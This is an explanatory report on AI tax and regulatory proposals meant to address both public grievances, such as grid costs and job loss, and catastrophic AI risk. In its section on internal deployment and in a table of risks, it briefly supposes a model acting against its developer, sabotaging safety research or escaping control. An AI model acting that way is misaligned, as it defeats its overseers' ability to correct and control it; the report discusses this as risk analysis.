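# Policies meant to address both public complaints about AI and catastrophic AI risk

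## What would it mean for one AI policy to serve both popular grievances and catastrophic risk?

Popular grievances about artificial intelligence (AI) are the everyday complaints that sway voters, chiefly job loss, electricity prices, nearby data centers and harm to people who use AI products. Catastrophic risk is the risk that an advanced AI system causes or enables mass death or comparable damage, through misuse or because its developers lose control of it. People already feel the harms behind the grievances or expect them soon, whereas a catastrophe might never happen but would affect nearly everyone if it did. Lawmakers, researchers and campaigners have proposed several measures that might help with both: taxes on AI, halts on data-center construction, liability for developers, licenses for the largest computing jobs, and compulsory reporting of incidents. Part of the appeal is political,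 since safety rules might pass more easily alongside a measure that voters already want.

A dispute in Illinois is typical of the grievances. ComEd, the electric utility for northern Illinois, put the cost of connecting 30 data centers to its grid at $3.1 billion, according to company records described in CBS News' *It's estimated to cost ComEd more than $3 billion*. The developers had paid $721 million in deposits, and consumer groups warned that some $2 billion could end up on ordinary customers' bills. ComEd disputes this, saying that lines of credit secure another $1.1 billion and that any leftover cost of local distribution lines would fall on other large users. Both sides can count most of the money in dispute, and a state commission can rule on it.

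Unlike popular grievances, catastrophic risk can arise without the public noticing. Anthropic, one of the few companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, on the grounds that wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. For the six weeks before the announcement, the model was in use where few outsiders could examine it. Delaney and colleagues present the case as an example of exposure to risk, not of damage. No customers were involved, and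 the risk would not have shown up in anyone's electricity bill.

### The stages of an AI system's life

The two cases fall at different points in the life of an AI system. Companies first buy chips and house them in data centers. They then carry out a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The developer's own staff use the model next, and this internal deployment may last weeks or months. The developer then releases the model to outsiders. Use, or inference, means running the finished model to produce answers or actions.

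| Stage | Popular grievances | Catastrophic pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Electricity and water prices, local construction | None directly, but every later stage needs the computing power |
| Training | Unpaid use of creators' work, some of the electricity demand | Dangerous abilities come into being; someone may tamper with the model |
| Internal deployment | Few that outsiders can see | Theft of the model, misuse by insiders, sabotage, a model acting against its developer |
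| Release | Harmful products reach the public | A published model cannot be taken back |
| Use | Job loss, harm to users, the rest of the electricity demand | Large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control |

Much of the public anger about AI is directed at data centers, the part of AI that people can see. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), citing the tracking group Data Center Watch, reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. It treats these land-use fights as a proxy for wider worry about jobs and daily life. That makes data centers a tempting target for policy. Because all AI training and use depend on computing power, a rule on data centers could in principle reach all of it, but it would affect hospital billing software and weapons research alike.

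The training and internal deployment stages give the public little to complain about but carry some of the gravest risks. Delaney and colleagues identify two sources of danger inside a company, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee or contractor who abuses privileged access. Either could sabotage safety research, use the model's abilities for a mass attack, or copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) outside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that far less is known about how firms decide on internal use than about public releases. Delaney and colleagues also expect the problem to grow, because a model that speeds up AI research is worth keeping from competitors, so a developer may hold its best systems back for longer. A law that applies only to products on sale would then miss the most capable models.

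Release matters most when a developer publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that the developer cannot then revise choices it made during training, and that outsiders can remove the model's safeguards. The gap in dangerous capabilities between the versions with and without safeguards widens as models get larger.

A single policy looks most promising at the stage of use, where the table lists both popular grievances and catastrophic risks, but problems that arise at the same stage can have different causes. Almost nothing that would restrain an insurer from replacing its claims clerks with a model would restrain a criminal from using the same model to look for holes in a power company's software. A rule on all use would reach both of them, but it would also reach many harmless customers.

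### Externalities and the Pigouvian tax

Economists call all costs of this kind externalities, and the shared name is a large part of why a common remedy seems natural. An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price of the product leaves out. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) works through the standard example, pollution. A factory owner weighs wages and materials against sales, ignores the damage to people living near the smokestack, and so produces more than is good for society as a whole. The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou. He wrote in *The Economics of Welfare* that smoke in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and made people spend more on laundry and artificial light, and that nobody charged the factories for it.

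His remedy was a tax equal to the harm. Suppose the last ton a factory makes earns it $20, and the smoke from that ton costs the neighbors $30. Without a tax, the factory makes the ton, and the factory and its neighbors together are $10 worse off. With a tax of $30 a ton, the factory makes only the tons that earn more than $30. The government doesn't have to ban anything or decide which tons are worth their smoke.

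Private bargaining can sometimes achieve the same result. A landlord can pay a polluter to cut back, if the extra rent exceeds the payment. Helbling says this requires, among other conditions, that bargaining costs be low and that neither party know more than the other. Bargaining cannot work for catastrophic AI risk because the whole exposed population cannot negotiate with a handful of developers, who also know far more about their models than outsiders do.

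Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to AI and list electricity prices, job loss and catastrophic risk as possible externalities. The label fits electricity prices and catastrophic risk well enough, since firms keep the gains while others bear the cost or the danger. It fits job loss less well. Faivre and Cen grant that replacing a worker is not in itself an externality, and they count only the spillovers, such as weaker spending, heavier demand for public support and lower payroll tax revenue.

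A single tax would be a poor way to correct all three, for several reasons. The tax should equal the harm done by one more unit of the activity. A utility can meter a kilowatt-hour and estimate what it costs the neighbors, whereas Faivre and Cen call the probability and size of a catastrophe "inherently speculative". The tax would also need to fall at different points in the supply chain. Where harm grows with use, as it does with electricity, they see a case for charging close to the customer. Where harm arises in production and can't be reversed, as with a powerful model that anyone can obtain without safeguards, they would charge further up the chain. Finally, a firm can pay a tax and carry on, which is tolerable when the money can repair the damage. No payment can repair mass death, so a tax reduces catastrophic risk only if it deters the conduct.

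### Tinbergen's rule

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen modeled economic policy as a system of equations, with one equation for each target a government wants to hit and one unknown for each instrument it can adjust. The system usually has a solution only if there are at least as many independent instruments as targets.

In an example with invented numbers, a legislature puts a levy on the electricity that data centers use. Each cent per kilowatt-hour raises enough to take $5 off a household's monthly bill and, by making computing more expensive, cuts frontier training by 1%. If the legislature wants bills to be $10 lower, it sets the levy at 2 cents, and training falls by 2%. If it also wants training to fall by 20%, it needs a levy of 20 cents, and every household then receives $100 a month. One rate would meet both targets only by luck. If the legislature also requires licenses for training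 runs, it can keep the levy at 2 cents and use the licenses to cut training by the other 18 percentage points.

Tinbergen's rule concerns the number of instruments and doesn't require each one to have a single effect, though critics have used it to condemn any instrument with more than one purpose. Schader, Lampkin and colleagues (2014) make this point in *The role of multi-target policy instruments in agri-environmental policy mixes*, which looks at European payments to organic farmers. Economists had called these inefficient because one payment pursued many environmental aims. The paper argues that a payment with several effects is sound within a mix that has enough other instruments, provided governments can adjust each one without moving the rest. It may even be cheaper, if one inspection can cover several aims. The paper also points out that the difficulty arises when targets are fixed.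 A government that wants somewhat lower bills and somewhat less danger, with no figure for either, can get both from a single levy.

That last concession matters for AI, where hardly anyone has quantified the safety target. But it does not justify a measure that has almost no effect on danger, and it does not settle how many targets there are. Braathen (2007), in *Instrument Mixes for Environmental Policy*, found from case studies that both targets and instruments are hard to count. Popular grievances alone include at least four targets, and the hypothetical levy above did nothing for people who had lost their jobs.

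### Three ways of combining the aims

In the strict sense, a dual-purpose measure is a single rule or tax that by itself reduces both a popular grievance and catastrophic risk. Its advantage is that a legislature cannot drop one aim and keep the other. Its drawback, which Tinbergen identified, is that a setting strict enough for catastrophic risk may be far too strict for the grievance, or the reverse.

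An earmarked tax, whose revenue must by law go to a given purpose, can serve both aims. Pigou cited an older example, Britain's duty on petrol, which charged the motorists who wore out the roads and funded the roads' upkeep. For AI, a tax prompted by public complaints about data centers could fund government testing of frontier models. Faivre and Cen think public oversight needs such a source of money. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could receive up to $10 million in the 2026 federal budget. Faivre and Cen also warn that without an earmark the revenue may go to unrelated spending. Several American proposals would instead send money from AI companies to workers and the public, so any gain in safety would have to come from the tax itself.

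A package is one law with separate provisions, some aimed at grievances and others at catastrophic risk. It meets Tinbergen's condition most easily because legislators can set each provision on its own. But they can also delete a provision on its own, and people who favor AI safety rules disagree about whether the popular provisions would help the safety provisions pass or crowd them out.

### Three questions, and an easy case

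Three questions distinguish these arrangements in practice. The first is what a company or person would do differently once the measure took effect. The second is whether that change would reduce catastrophic risk by making a dangerous model less likely to be trained, stolen, published or misused. The third is who benefits, which depends partly on how any revenue is earmarked and partly on who bears the cost, since a company may recover a tax from its customers through higher prices.

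An easy test case is a rule that data centers must pay for their own grid connections. It responds to a real grievance. Across four large US grids, data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth in 2025, according to a Cornell University study summarized in Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*. Other customers paid the remaining $5.13 billion. One cause is that utilities often divide the cost of new equipment among customers according to past consumption, and a data center that hasn't been built yet has none.

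The rule changes who pays for wires and substations. It may also change how much capacity companies ask for, because some file duplicate requests with several utilities. Ohio's regulator has approved a similar rule, under which a large data center pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. Faivre and Cen describe the arrangement as protection against speculative projects and note that critics find flaws in it.

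Making developers pay the full cost of their grid connections does not make their models safer. If Anthropic had covered every dollar of grid cost behind Mythos Preview, its staff would still have had the same system for the same six weeks. Higher connection fees might delay some construction, but a company that can finance a frontier training run has strong reason to pay them.

The benefit goes to the utility's other customers, and sometimes to people further away, since residents of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help pay for upgrades that serve data centers in Virginia. Its size varies. In Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, discuss their modeling of one very large new customer. It cut everyone else's rates by around 6% or raised them by roughly 9%, depending on factors that included the charging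 rules, spare capacity on the grid and whether the customer turned up as promised. Greenbaum (2026), in *The US Is Making Data Centers Pay For Grid Access*, cautions that making data centers pay their share will not by itself stop the broader rise in bills. More states are nonetheless adopting special tariffs for very large users, as Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

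## What do the proposed AI taxes fall on, and what would displaced workers get?

Making data centers pay for their own wires doesn't help workers who lose their jobs to AI. In 2026 several members of Congress proposed making the AI industry pay for those job losses too, through taxes on its data centers, sales or shares. Only some of the proposals would send the money to people who lose work.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) groups the options by who would pay. Ten of the 34 taxes would fall on data-center operators, their investors and cloud providers, and another ten on AI companies and their business customers. The rest would fall on buyers and traders of chips, companies that collect data, employers who automate, and businesses and wealthy people in general. Ramzanali argues for new taxes on the grounds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate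 income tax, while about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, revenue that would shrink if AI replaced workers.

None of the proposals in the table below had become law by the end of November 2026. Senator Ron Wyden's was a discussion draft, Senator Ruben Gallego's was a policy paper, and the others were bills, which lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The law firm Mayer Brown expects the bills' sponsors to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses and Wyden will chair the Senate committee that writes tax law (*The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress*, 2026). Dashes mark figures missing from both Mayer Brown's summary and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

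| Sponsor | What the tax falls on | Rate | Revenue estimate | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Receipts of data-center operators, who also lose several tax breaks | Undecided | – | Help for workers, through a companion bill |
| Gallego | Gross revenue of data centers | 10% | – | – |
| Salinas | Electricity used by data centers above 1 megawatt | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | $1.76 billion a year | Public lands, housing, waste cleanup, infrastructure |
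| Moreno | State and local incentives given to large AI data centers | 100% | – | – |
| Warner, tax bill | AI data centers, which lose bonus depreciation | No new tax | $29.9 billion over ten years | General revenue |
| Warner, worker fund | AI data centers, which lose bonus depreciation | No new tax | – | Training and support for workers, for five years |
| Casar | Large AI companies' tokens or revenue | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | – | Public jobs |
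| Kelly | Digital advertising, AI use and excess profits of the largest technology companies | – | – | Worker programs, higher unemployment benefits |
| Sanders | Shares in companies with over $200 million a year in AI receipts | 50% of the company | – | Payments and services for all residents |

### Data-center receipts and electricity

Wyden wants to tax operators' gross receipts from selling data-center services, with no deduction for costs. In August 2026 the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* suggested a "low single-digit rate". The draft bill that followed in October left the rate open, according to Mayer Brown, but provided for a higher rate on data centers that serve hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud networks.

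The August paper gives a lot of space to companies that run their own models in their own data centers. Nobody bills them for that computing, so there are no receipts to tax. The staff propose a deemed minimum. Officials would add up what the site costs to run, including a portion of the price of buildings and equipment, and add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on that sum or on its actual receipts, whichever was larger. For example, using invented figures, a company with costs of $1 billion a year, a 20% margin and a 3% tax rate would owe $36 million a year even if it sold no computing. The tax would therefore cover training runs and internal deployment, although neither produces a sale.

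The staff paper suggests applying the rule to operators with more than $25 billion in data-center assets and to sites that mostly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Small local operators and ordinary company IT departments would pay nothing. For all but the largest companies, the tax would shrink in proportion to the equipment they installed before 2024.

If an operator keeps $15 of every $100 it takes in and cannot raise its prices, a 3% tax on receipts would take a fifth of its profit, while Gallego's proposed 10% tax would take two-thirds.

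A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would instead tax electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. She projects that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. A 100-megawatt site running at full load all year would owe $8.76 million. Virginia has already put a surtax on data centers' electricity. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026) reports that the state kept its tax exemption for data-center investment and added a charge on operation as a stand-in for the costs that the sites impose on others.

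### Tax breaks withdrawn

Bonus depreciation lets a firm deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it. Senator Mark Warner would end this for AI data centers, except those that earn a strong enough green-building certificate, according to Mayer Brown. The Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes the change, estimates that his bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years (quoted by the law firm Akin in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think*, 2026). The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which estimates the cost of tax laws for Congress, estimated that the break would cost $362.7 billion across all industries from 2025 to 2034.

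Most of the revenue from ending bonus depreciation comes from timing. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and pays the 21% corporate tax rate. With bonus depreciation, it deducts the full billion at once and saves $210 million in tax that year. Without it, assuming for simplicity equal deductions over five years, the company saves $42 million a year. The total saving is the same, but the Treasury collects $168 million more in the first year and $42 million less in each of the next four. Ending the break therefore raises the most money while construction is growing. If construction fell sharply, the Treasury could for a time collect less than under the old rule.

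Warner's second bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, would make the same change and transfer the extra revenue to workers each year for five years. The $29.9 billion estimate is for his other bill, which has no five-year limit, so it is a poor guide to what the fund would receive. The timing matters more here because, if a recession cost many people their jobs and slowed data-center construction, the fund's income would fall just when more people needed it.

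Republican Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would impose a federal tax on large AI data centers equal to the incentives they receive from state and local governments. If a county waived $50 million in property tax, the company would owe the federal government $50 million, so the county would give up revenue without benefiting the company. Counties that understood this would stop offering the waivers. The more the tax discouraged waivers, the less it would raise, and the gain would go to local budgets rather than a federal fund.

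### Tokens, profits and shares

Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would tax AI companies at either 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of text that developers use to measure and bill for use of a model, or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or lower, and they increase as unemployment rises above that. The token tax would be the larger one only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which might happen if it gave much of its service away, depending on how the Treasury valued the free tokens.

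A known weakness of such plans is the difficulty of defining a token. In *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, attributes this difficulty to software's ability to divide and rearrange data without limit. Developers also count tokens in different ways. Casar's use of revenue as an alternative tax base would limit the damage from manipulated token counts.

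Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced on September 24, 2026, would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use (measured by the data generated), and the "excess profits" of AI firms. Roll Call reports that the revenue would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Kelly's office gave no estimate of the yearly revenue. The leading AI developers make no profit yet, so the excess-profits tax might raise little from them at first.

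Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would tax AI companies in shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. The fund would then own half the company, halving existing owners' stakes. Sponsors and reporters call this a one-time tax, although the company would also owe the fund a matching share for each share it issued later. The bill covers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as firms that sell AI chips, run AI data centers or make advanced robots, if their AI receipts exceed $200 million a year. A conglomerate would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only that business would owe the tax.

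None of the proposals in the table bases its charge on the size of a training run. Sanders's tax comes closest, since one way for a company to fall under it is to develop or sell a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, but that threshold doesn't affect how much the company pays. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an essay Casar published in May, called for a tax based on tokens and the computing power used to train and run models. His August bill bases the tax on token value and revenue instead. Ramzanali's list includes taxes on computer equipment and fees on chip imports or exports, which would be more closely tied to training.

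Proposals outside the United States are vaguer. Bloomberg Government found that governments wanted to tax AI but struggled to define what they would tax. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called for a Europe-wide AI tax in 2024 but admitted that he did not know how to design one. The closest foreign precedent with numbers concerns automation in general. In 2017, South Korea's government moved to cut a tax credit for investment in automated equipment, then worth 3% to 7% of the cost, by up to two percentage points. Like Warner's bills, this reduced a subsidy, though the press called it a robot tax.

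### What a displaced worker would receive

Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. If the claims clerk had earned $1,200 a week and no cap applied, she would receive at least $900 a week, or $23,400 in all. Kelly would also fund paid routes into jobs that depend on human judgment, trust and physical presence.

Wyden proposes to help displaced workers through the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a companion to his tax draft. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the act would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend benefits in downturns and create an allowance for jobseekers, including gig workers, whom ordinary unemployment insurance often doesn't cover. A new program, Transition Wages, would support people displaced by AI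 while they retrain. The committee presents the data-center excise as a way to pay for worker assistance, but the tax and the benefits are in separate drafts, so Congress could pass either one alone.

Warner's worker fund would mainly pay for training. The clerk might get an account to spend with an approved training provider, along with help with child care, transport or housing while she studied. One program would help her earn a degree or certificate in a field that needs workers. She would pay a third of the cost when she enrolled and another third if she didn't finish, which is a real risk for someone with no wage. Employers could also get grants to retrain or reassign staff instead of laying them off, and would have to return any money they misused. Although the fund is legally separate, the Labor Department could spend from it only when Congress appropriated the money.

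Casar argues that retraining alone will fail if mass unemployment arrives, because there would be too few jobs to train for. His bill would create a Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal's Works Progress Administration, to fund jobs in fields such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax rate would rise with unemployment so that the program could grow with need.

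A 3% tax raises $3 billion from each $100 billion of AI revenue. If a public job cost $60,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would fund 50,000 jobs. One percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and jobs for all of them would cost about $100 billion a year, as much as the entire revenue being taxed in this example. Casar's plan could cushion a modest rise in unemployment, but a rise on the scale he warns of would require a much larger industry to tax or other sources of money. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whose views Leddy summarizes, expect a special tax on AI to do far less than its supporters hope and would rather see lawmakers revise the taxation of capital in general.

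Sanders's bill would give displaced workers the same benefits as everyone else. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less its running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing. If the government's shares were worth $1 trillion, that would be at most $50 billion, or about $150 per US resident. The bill also bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mostly from dividends, which unprofitable companies seldom pay.

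Casar, Kelly and Warner, in his fund bill, would put money into a fund meant for workers, and Wyden intends to spend the revenue from his tax on them. Salinas would earmark revenue for other purposes. Mayer Brown's summary lists no worker fund for Gallego's tax, Moreno's tax or Warner's first bill. Lawmakers could spend that revenue on anything.

Neither Warner's fund bill nor Sanders's bill provides money for safety testing, and testing is not among the job programs that Casar's office lists or the spending that Roll Call reports in Kelly's bill. Kelly's fund might leave room for it, since the fund's purpose includes "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption" of AI. The cost would be small, since the federal testing body's budget of up to $10 million is about a third of one percent of what Warner's tax bill would raise in an average year.

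Only Sanders's bill has a direct link to safety, through shareholder votes. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and place directors on company boards, with instructions to promote public safety, worker welfare, competition, the environment and financial soundness. Those directors could put public safety ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties. But the bill doesn't rank the five goals, so a director could just as easily cite it to justify protecting jobs or solvency.

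### Proving that AI took the job

A program for workers displaced by AI needs a way to identify them. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) counted 54,694 American job losses in 2025 in which employers or others cited AI as a factor, about 5% of the more than 1.1 million announced cuts. These citations are weak evidence that AI caused the losses. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors like to hear about automation, and others may not mention AI, to avoid bad publicity. The summary of Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a separate bill, says that AI is so far mainly changing jobs rather than eliminating them, and that the country lacks usable data on its effects.

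AI can reduce employment without a layoff to investigate. A firm that uses a model to do junior analysts' work may stop hiring them, and the graduates who would have had those jobs cannot point to an employer who dismissed them. A travel agent may lose work because customers have started using a chatbot, even though her employer has never bought any AI.

Warner's fund avoids most of this problem because no worker would have to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of a job loss. The Labor Department would instead pick priority groups using evidence such as unemployment claims, wage records, hiring trends and occupations' exposure to AI. These groups would include recent graduates facing weak hiring. Some money would go to people whom AI never affected, but that seems a reasonable trade if the alternative is a test that few could pass. Bills that require employers to report AI-related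 layoffs would improve the data but would not settle whether AI caused a particular worker's job loss.

When a company downloads a model with published weights, there may be no seller to tax. Casar's bill would instead tax the company that runs the model if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to decide whether a company with fewer clerks had saved on wages because of the model or for some other reason, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

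### Evidence from help for workers hurt by trade

The United States has tried something similar with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining, extended income support and other help to workers who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Groups of workers petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether trade had contributed enough to the layoffs. The department's authority to approve new groups lapsed in 2022.

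The department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more readily than others, so similar groups of laid-off workers could get different answers by luck. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman compared such groups using Census earnings records. He estimated that workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income while they did so, but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. They worked more and earned higher wages. The yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year.

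An earlier evaluation by Peter Schochet, Ronald D'Amico and colleagues (2012), *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Under the 2002 Amendments*, found worse results. It matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits and found that participants worked and earned less over the next four years. The four-year period may explain part of the difference from Hyman's results, because it includes all the time spent in training but only some of the benefit. Hyman's comparison is also more convincing, since people who choose a long retraining program may have worse prospects in ways that records don't show.

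Hyman's result is evidence for worker funds, but it applies to training and income support combined, and to workers whose approval depended on which investigator handled their case. Most of them had left factory jobs for other work that imports did not threaten. A clerk who retrains as a bookkeeper because of AI may find that the next model does bookkeeping too, and the gain could then fade well before ten years.

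Wage insurance carries less of that risk, because it doesn't depend on guessing which skills will last. It pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to people aged 50 and over. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below that age. Eligible workers found work sooner and earned more in total over the long run. The extra taxes they paid and the savings on benefits they no longer drew covered the program's cost. In Warner's fund, wage insurance is one of several things a limited pilot program may pay for.

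## Would an AI tax slow dangerous development as well as raise money?

Wage insurance and public jobs need steady funding, and an AI tax provides it only while people keep paying for AI. Supporters who worry about catastrophic risk hope the same tax will reduce or at least delay frontier development. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an essay for the Tax Policy Center, that these goals conflict. A tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* finds the same split among supporters of taxing compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Some want to slow AI down, and others want to replace the tax revenue that would be lost if wages shrank.

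How much the two goals conflict depends on price elasticity, e, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. If developers add all of a tax at rate t to their prices, use falls to (1+t)^(−e) times its untaxed level. The government collects t × S × (1+t)^(−e), where S is sales without the tax. When e is 1 or less, every increase in the rate both cuts use and raises more money. When e is above 1, revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(e−1), which is 100% if e is 2, and falls at higher rates.

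Demand for cigarettes has low price elasticity. In rich countries a 10% price rise cuts smoking by roughly 4%, so governments have repeatedly raised the tax and gained revenue while reducing the number of smokers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that short-run elasticities for language models are just above one. At that elasticity, the tax rate that raises the most revenue is far above any rate Congress is considering. The estimate is preliminary, though, and covers customers who buy access to models rather than developers who train them. Elasticities also tend to rise over time as buyers find substitutes. Gordon and Patel are right that each further increase in the rate adds less revenue than the last, but the rate could rise a long way before slowing development further meant raising less money.

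### The double dividend

Economists have debated a similar hope since the early 1990s, when David Pearce suggested that a carbon tax could produce a "double dividend". It would cut pollution and raise money the government could use to reduce taxes that discourage work or investment. Lawrence Goulder later distinguished two versions of the claim. The weak version, which few economists dispute, is that using the money to cut those taxes is better than handing it out in equal sums. The strong version is that replacing those taxes with a carbon tax would leave the economy better off even if the pollution did no harm.

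Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij showed in 1994 why the strong claim usually fails. If a carbon tax raises the price of everything a worker buys by 2%, her wage buys about 2% less, much as if the government had raised her income tax. The carbon tax therefore also discourages work, and because it falls on a narrower range of goods, it tends to be less efficient than the tax it replaces. Both dividends can still occur when the existing tax system is badly unbalanced.

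Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that governments tax labor more heavily than capital, so a firm has a tax reason to choose a model over a person even when the two cost the same before tax. A tax on AI would then remove this distortion. Reason Foundation quotes the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who object to taxing computing resources. They compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", because it would raise the cost of everything made with AI. They object less to taxing AI services that consumers buy for themselves.

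Most of the bills in Congress would not cut other taxes, so their second dividend would be whatever the worker programs achieve. The trade program's record suggests that this could be worthwhile. The bills' first dividend would be a reduction in catastrophic risk, which would depend on how long a tax held back the most dangerous models.

### How much delay a tax would buy

Suppose a government taxes compute, developers bear the full tax, and the amount of compute they use would otherwise grow g-fold every year. The tax cuts compute to (1+t)^(−e) of its former path, and growth then continues at the old pace from the lower level. Each milestone arrives late by the time that growth needs to make up the difference:

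delay in years = e × ln(1+t) / ln(g)

If e is 1 and growth is fivefold per year, a 10% tax would cause a delay of 0.095 divided by 1.609 years, or about 22 days. A 100% tax would cause a delay of about 157 days.

If recent press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined sales of about $135 billion a year. A 10% tax on those sales would raise $13.5 billion a year if customers didn't cut back, more than a thousand times the current budget of the federal testing body. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August, from a single source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Neither company has confirmed its figure. The table below accounts for lower spending by customers.

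| Elasticity | Delay from a 10% tax | Revenue from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax | Revenue from a 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 days | $12.9 billion | 79 days | $95.5 billion |
| 1 | 22 days | $12.3 billion | 157 days | $67.5 billion |
| 2 | 43 days | $11.2 billion | 314 days | $33.8 billion |

The delay column is based on a tax on compute, including compute used for training, while the revenue column is based on a tax on sales. A sales tax would delay training only indirectly, by leaving developers with less money to spend on it.

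An elasticity of 1 is a reasonable starting point for training, because it describes a developer with a fixed budget. If compute costs 10% more, the same money buys a training run about 9% smaller. A developer that fears falling behind may instead borrow more to train the model it had planned, so the elasticity and the delay would both be close to zero. A developer with nervous investors might cut back by more than a fixed budget would require.

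The delay from a tax also depends on how fast compute grows. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that the cumulative compute behind frontier models doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. At that rate, a 10% tax delays development by 25 days and a 100% tax by six months. Better algorithms shorten the delay. If compute grew fivefold a year and better algorithms made each unit go three times as far every year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and the two delays would be about 13 and 93 days.

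Under any of these assumptions, a tax at a constant rate delays development only once. Every later model arrives 22 days late, but the interval between models doesn't change, so safety researchers get no more time to study each generation. To slow growth itself, the tax must keep rising. Holding yearly growth to fourfold instead of fivefold, if e is 1, requires the price of compute to rise by a quarter every year, which means a tax of 25% in the first year, 56% in the second, 95% in the third and about 205% in the fifth. None of the bills in Congress has such a schedule, though Casar's rates do rise with unemployment.

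Twenty-two days is about half as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. A delay that long could help if someone had a specific use for the time, such as patching software before a release. A delay of several months would matter more, but it would require tax rates well above anything now proposed.

### Tokens or computing operations

The two leading ways to directly tax AI activity apply at different stages of a model's life. A token tax applies to what customers buy, while a FLOP tax applies to floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform, whoever runs them and for any purpose, including training.

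| Tax or limit | Training | Internal deployment | Sales to customers | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | No | No | Yes | Redefining tokens, running one's own model |
| FLOP tax | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fewer operations per task, moving data centers abroad |
| Windfall-profit tax | No | No | No | Shifting profits to other countries |
| Compute permits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Chips outside the permit system |

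Irwin and colleagues make the fullest case for the token tax. The government would add a percentage to what a provider bills for tokens at the point of sale. Because the tax would be collected where the customer is, countries without AI companies could also raise money, and developers could not avoid it by moving their servers. Only firms above a revenue threshold would pay, and only on final consumption, not business-to-business use.

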